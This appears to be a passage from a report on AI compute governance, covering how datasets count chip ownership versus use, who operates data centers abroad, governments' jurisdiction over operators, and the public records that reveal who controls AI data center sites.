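Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, and it may credit a technology company with chips that partly belong to outside investors. It counts rented computing as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear as owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the same kind of capacity by the developer that uses it, which places OpenAI and Anthropic among the largest. Google looks smaller by this count because it rents out many of its chips and uses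 others for products such as search, so its AI lab gets only part of what Google owns.

Of the two datasets, a government would want the user count if it were worried about one AI model pulling ahead, and the owner count if it were worried about a few suppliers choosing which developers can compete.

Finance companies complicate measures of concentration. Epoch AI's ownership method, dated April 2026, assigns every TPU to Google, though Epoch AI planned to revisit this once Broadcom began selling TPUs to outside customers. If Epoch AI now assigned AI XPV Platform's chips to the platform itself, Google's measured share would fall and ownership would look more dispersed, even though Anthropic would still use the same chips.

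### Who runs data centers outside the United States

Governments often build data centers at home to avoid depending on foreign ones. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined whether foreign companies run these data centers anyway. They searched 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024.

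Richardson and colleagues found the projects with an AI search tool, checked the sources by hand and recorded each operator's nationality. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. The recorded investments came to $360 billion.

American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment. For projects that reportedly involved AI, the figures were 27 and 56 percent. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects, accounting for 5 percent of the investment, which is probably too low because public information on Chinese projects is scarce.

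The same sample can support a claim that American companies are involved in about half of foreign AI capacity or in nearly all of it, depending on which roles are counted. American companies had some role, such as supplier, funder, owner or operator, in projects worth 68 percent of all the investment and 93 percent of the AI investment. Every AI project with public information about its chips used American designs.

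The largest gap is that projects with 36 percent of the investment had no known operator. The American-operated share of investment would be 48 percent if Americans ran none of these projects and 84 percent if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator, it was about 75 percent.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. They start with the estimated 54 percent of capacity in the United States and add 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. The calculation assumes that their sample represents the rest of the world, including China. If every unknown operator were American, the total would be 93 percent. The 54 percent comes from Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscale data centers, so it may not describe AI chips very well.

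The definition of an operator is also a problem because it covers any company that runs a data center or provides cloud services from it. The list of American operators includes Amazon's cloud arm, which can reassign chips between customers, and Equinix, which mainly runs colocation buildings and usually can't. A government could do far more through a company like Amazon's cloud arm, but the 48 percent figure counts both kinds.

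### What a government can demand from an operator

International law recognizes two main grounds for a government's authority over a data center. The territorial principle allows it to regulate what happens inside its borders, and the nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad as well. Even with jurisdiction, the government still needs a domestic law that authorizes the particular demand.

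With such a law, a government could require a cloud operator from its own country to hand over customer records, report large training runs or stop serving a particular customer. The United States and China already have laws that require their companies to provide certain data even if they store it abroad. Richardson and colleagues see this as a useful complement to export controls, because a government can regulate chips already in a foreign building through their operator.

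US authority over CoreWeave is limited at the company's data center in southern Norway, a 42 MW building it rents from the Norwegian company Bulk Infrastructure. With a suitable law, the US government could order CoreWeave to close a customer's account. But Norway could forbid CoreWeave to comply, and it could order Bulk or the local utility to cut the power. American officials could not enter the building without Norway's permission, and if CoreWeave refused to cooperate, they would have to penalize it in the United States.

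At Lake Mariner, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42 leases two buildings with a combined 58 MW. The United Arab Emirates could make demands of G42, but the buildings, the landlord and the power supply are all in New York.

A facility operator also can't hand over information it doesn't have, such as the names of a cloud tenant's customers. Richardson and colleagues note that real control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. They expect the United States would have to negotiate many of its claims with the host countries.

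### What outsiders can find out

Company filings are the best source on each party's rights. A listed landlord usually has to disclose a lease that is important to its business, which is why so much is public about former bitcoin miners. The same lease may be too small for a hyperscaler to mention, and a private neocloud may not have to file anything.

Permits are a better source of physical details. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers, the sites normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications can include blueprints, the number of buildings and the name of the facility's owner. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's size, but many of the largest AI sites now use much more power than their backup systems can supply.

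Applications for tax breaks can give even more detail. Documents xAI submitted to a development authority in Atlanta listed 11,000 H100 chips and about 1,400 older ones, according to records Globaia copied. Such detail is rare, and Epoch AI more often has to estimate the number of chips from a site's power.

Satellite images help with that estimate. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Where Epoch could check the method against other evidence, its results were 77 to 118 percent of the reference figure. But satellite images can't show who rents a building or whose work runs inside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

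County property records in the United States show who owns the land and which lenders hold mortgages on it. Tenants sometimes also record a short notice of their lease, which generally omits the rent. Lenders with a claim on equipment usually file a public notice in the state where the borrower is registered, and these notices can help identify who financed the chips.

Companies can comply with all these rules and still hide a lot. Redactions mostly conceal what each party may do. For example, the self-help clause is redacted in CoreWeave's Ellendale lease.

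Leasing through subsidiaries can hide the parent company and make tenants look less concentrated than they are. CoreWeave's subsidiary at Ellendale holds about 200 MW of the leases. An analyst who mistook it for an independent company would calculate a tenant index of about 2,750 for the six deals instead of 3,300, which is a sixth too low.

Unnamed tenants are harder to correct for, because there may be no public record linking them to the site. CleanSpark leased out 175 MW in Georgia to an unnamed tenant, and nobody outside the deal can add that capacity to the tenant's other holdings. The tenant could already have several gigawatts or be new to the business.

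### Signs that control is moving

Control over a site can change while the deed stays in the same name. An outsider could watch for these changes:

- A new tenant takes over the lease. A listed landlord would probably have to report this if the lease was large. It would matter most if the new tenant was a guarantor such as Google, since a transfer to a subsidiary may change little besides the lenders' rights.
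- The utility's customer changes. Regulators' case files may show this, as they did when Ensign Infrastructure replaced Crusoe in Armstrong County, Texas.
- A finance company buys the chips and leases them back, or a lender registers a claim on them. This is becoming more common. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to lease $40 billion of Nvidia chips in a deal that involves Apollo, according to Campbell, in *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips*. The user keeps the chips while it pays, but somebody else can claim them after a default.
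- A tenant exercises an option on more capacity. Each megawatt that AMD takes up at Core Scientific is one that no other tenant can rent.
- A tenant or guarantor becomes a large shareholder of its landlord. In the United States, an investor generally has to report a stake of more than 5 percent in a listed company. AMD's warrants vest at 12,222 shares for each megawatt it brings online, so its potential stake grows along with its use of the buildings. A seat on the board would be a stronger sign of influence than the shares alone.
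- Another company starts running the power and cooling. A new operator's name on an air-quality permit or job advertisements for the site may be the only public evidence.
- The end customer changes. This is the hardest change to see, because a cloud operator can make it with software and leave the building looking exactly the same. A new user in Epoch AI's database could be a sign of it, but could also mean that Epoch AI has found better information about the old arrangement.
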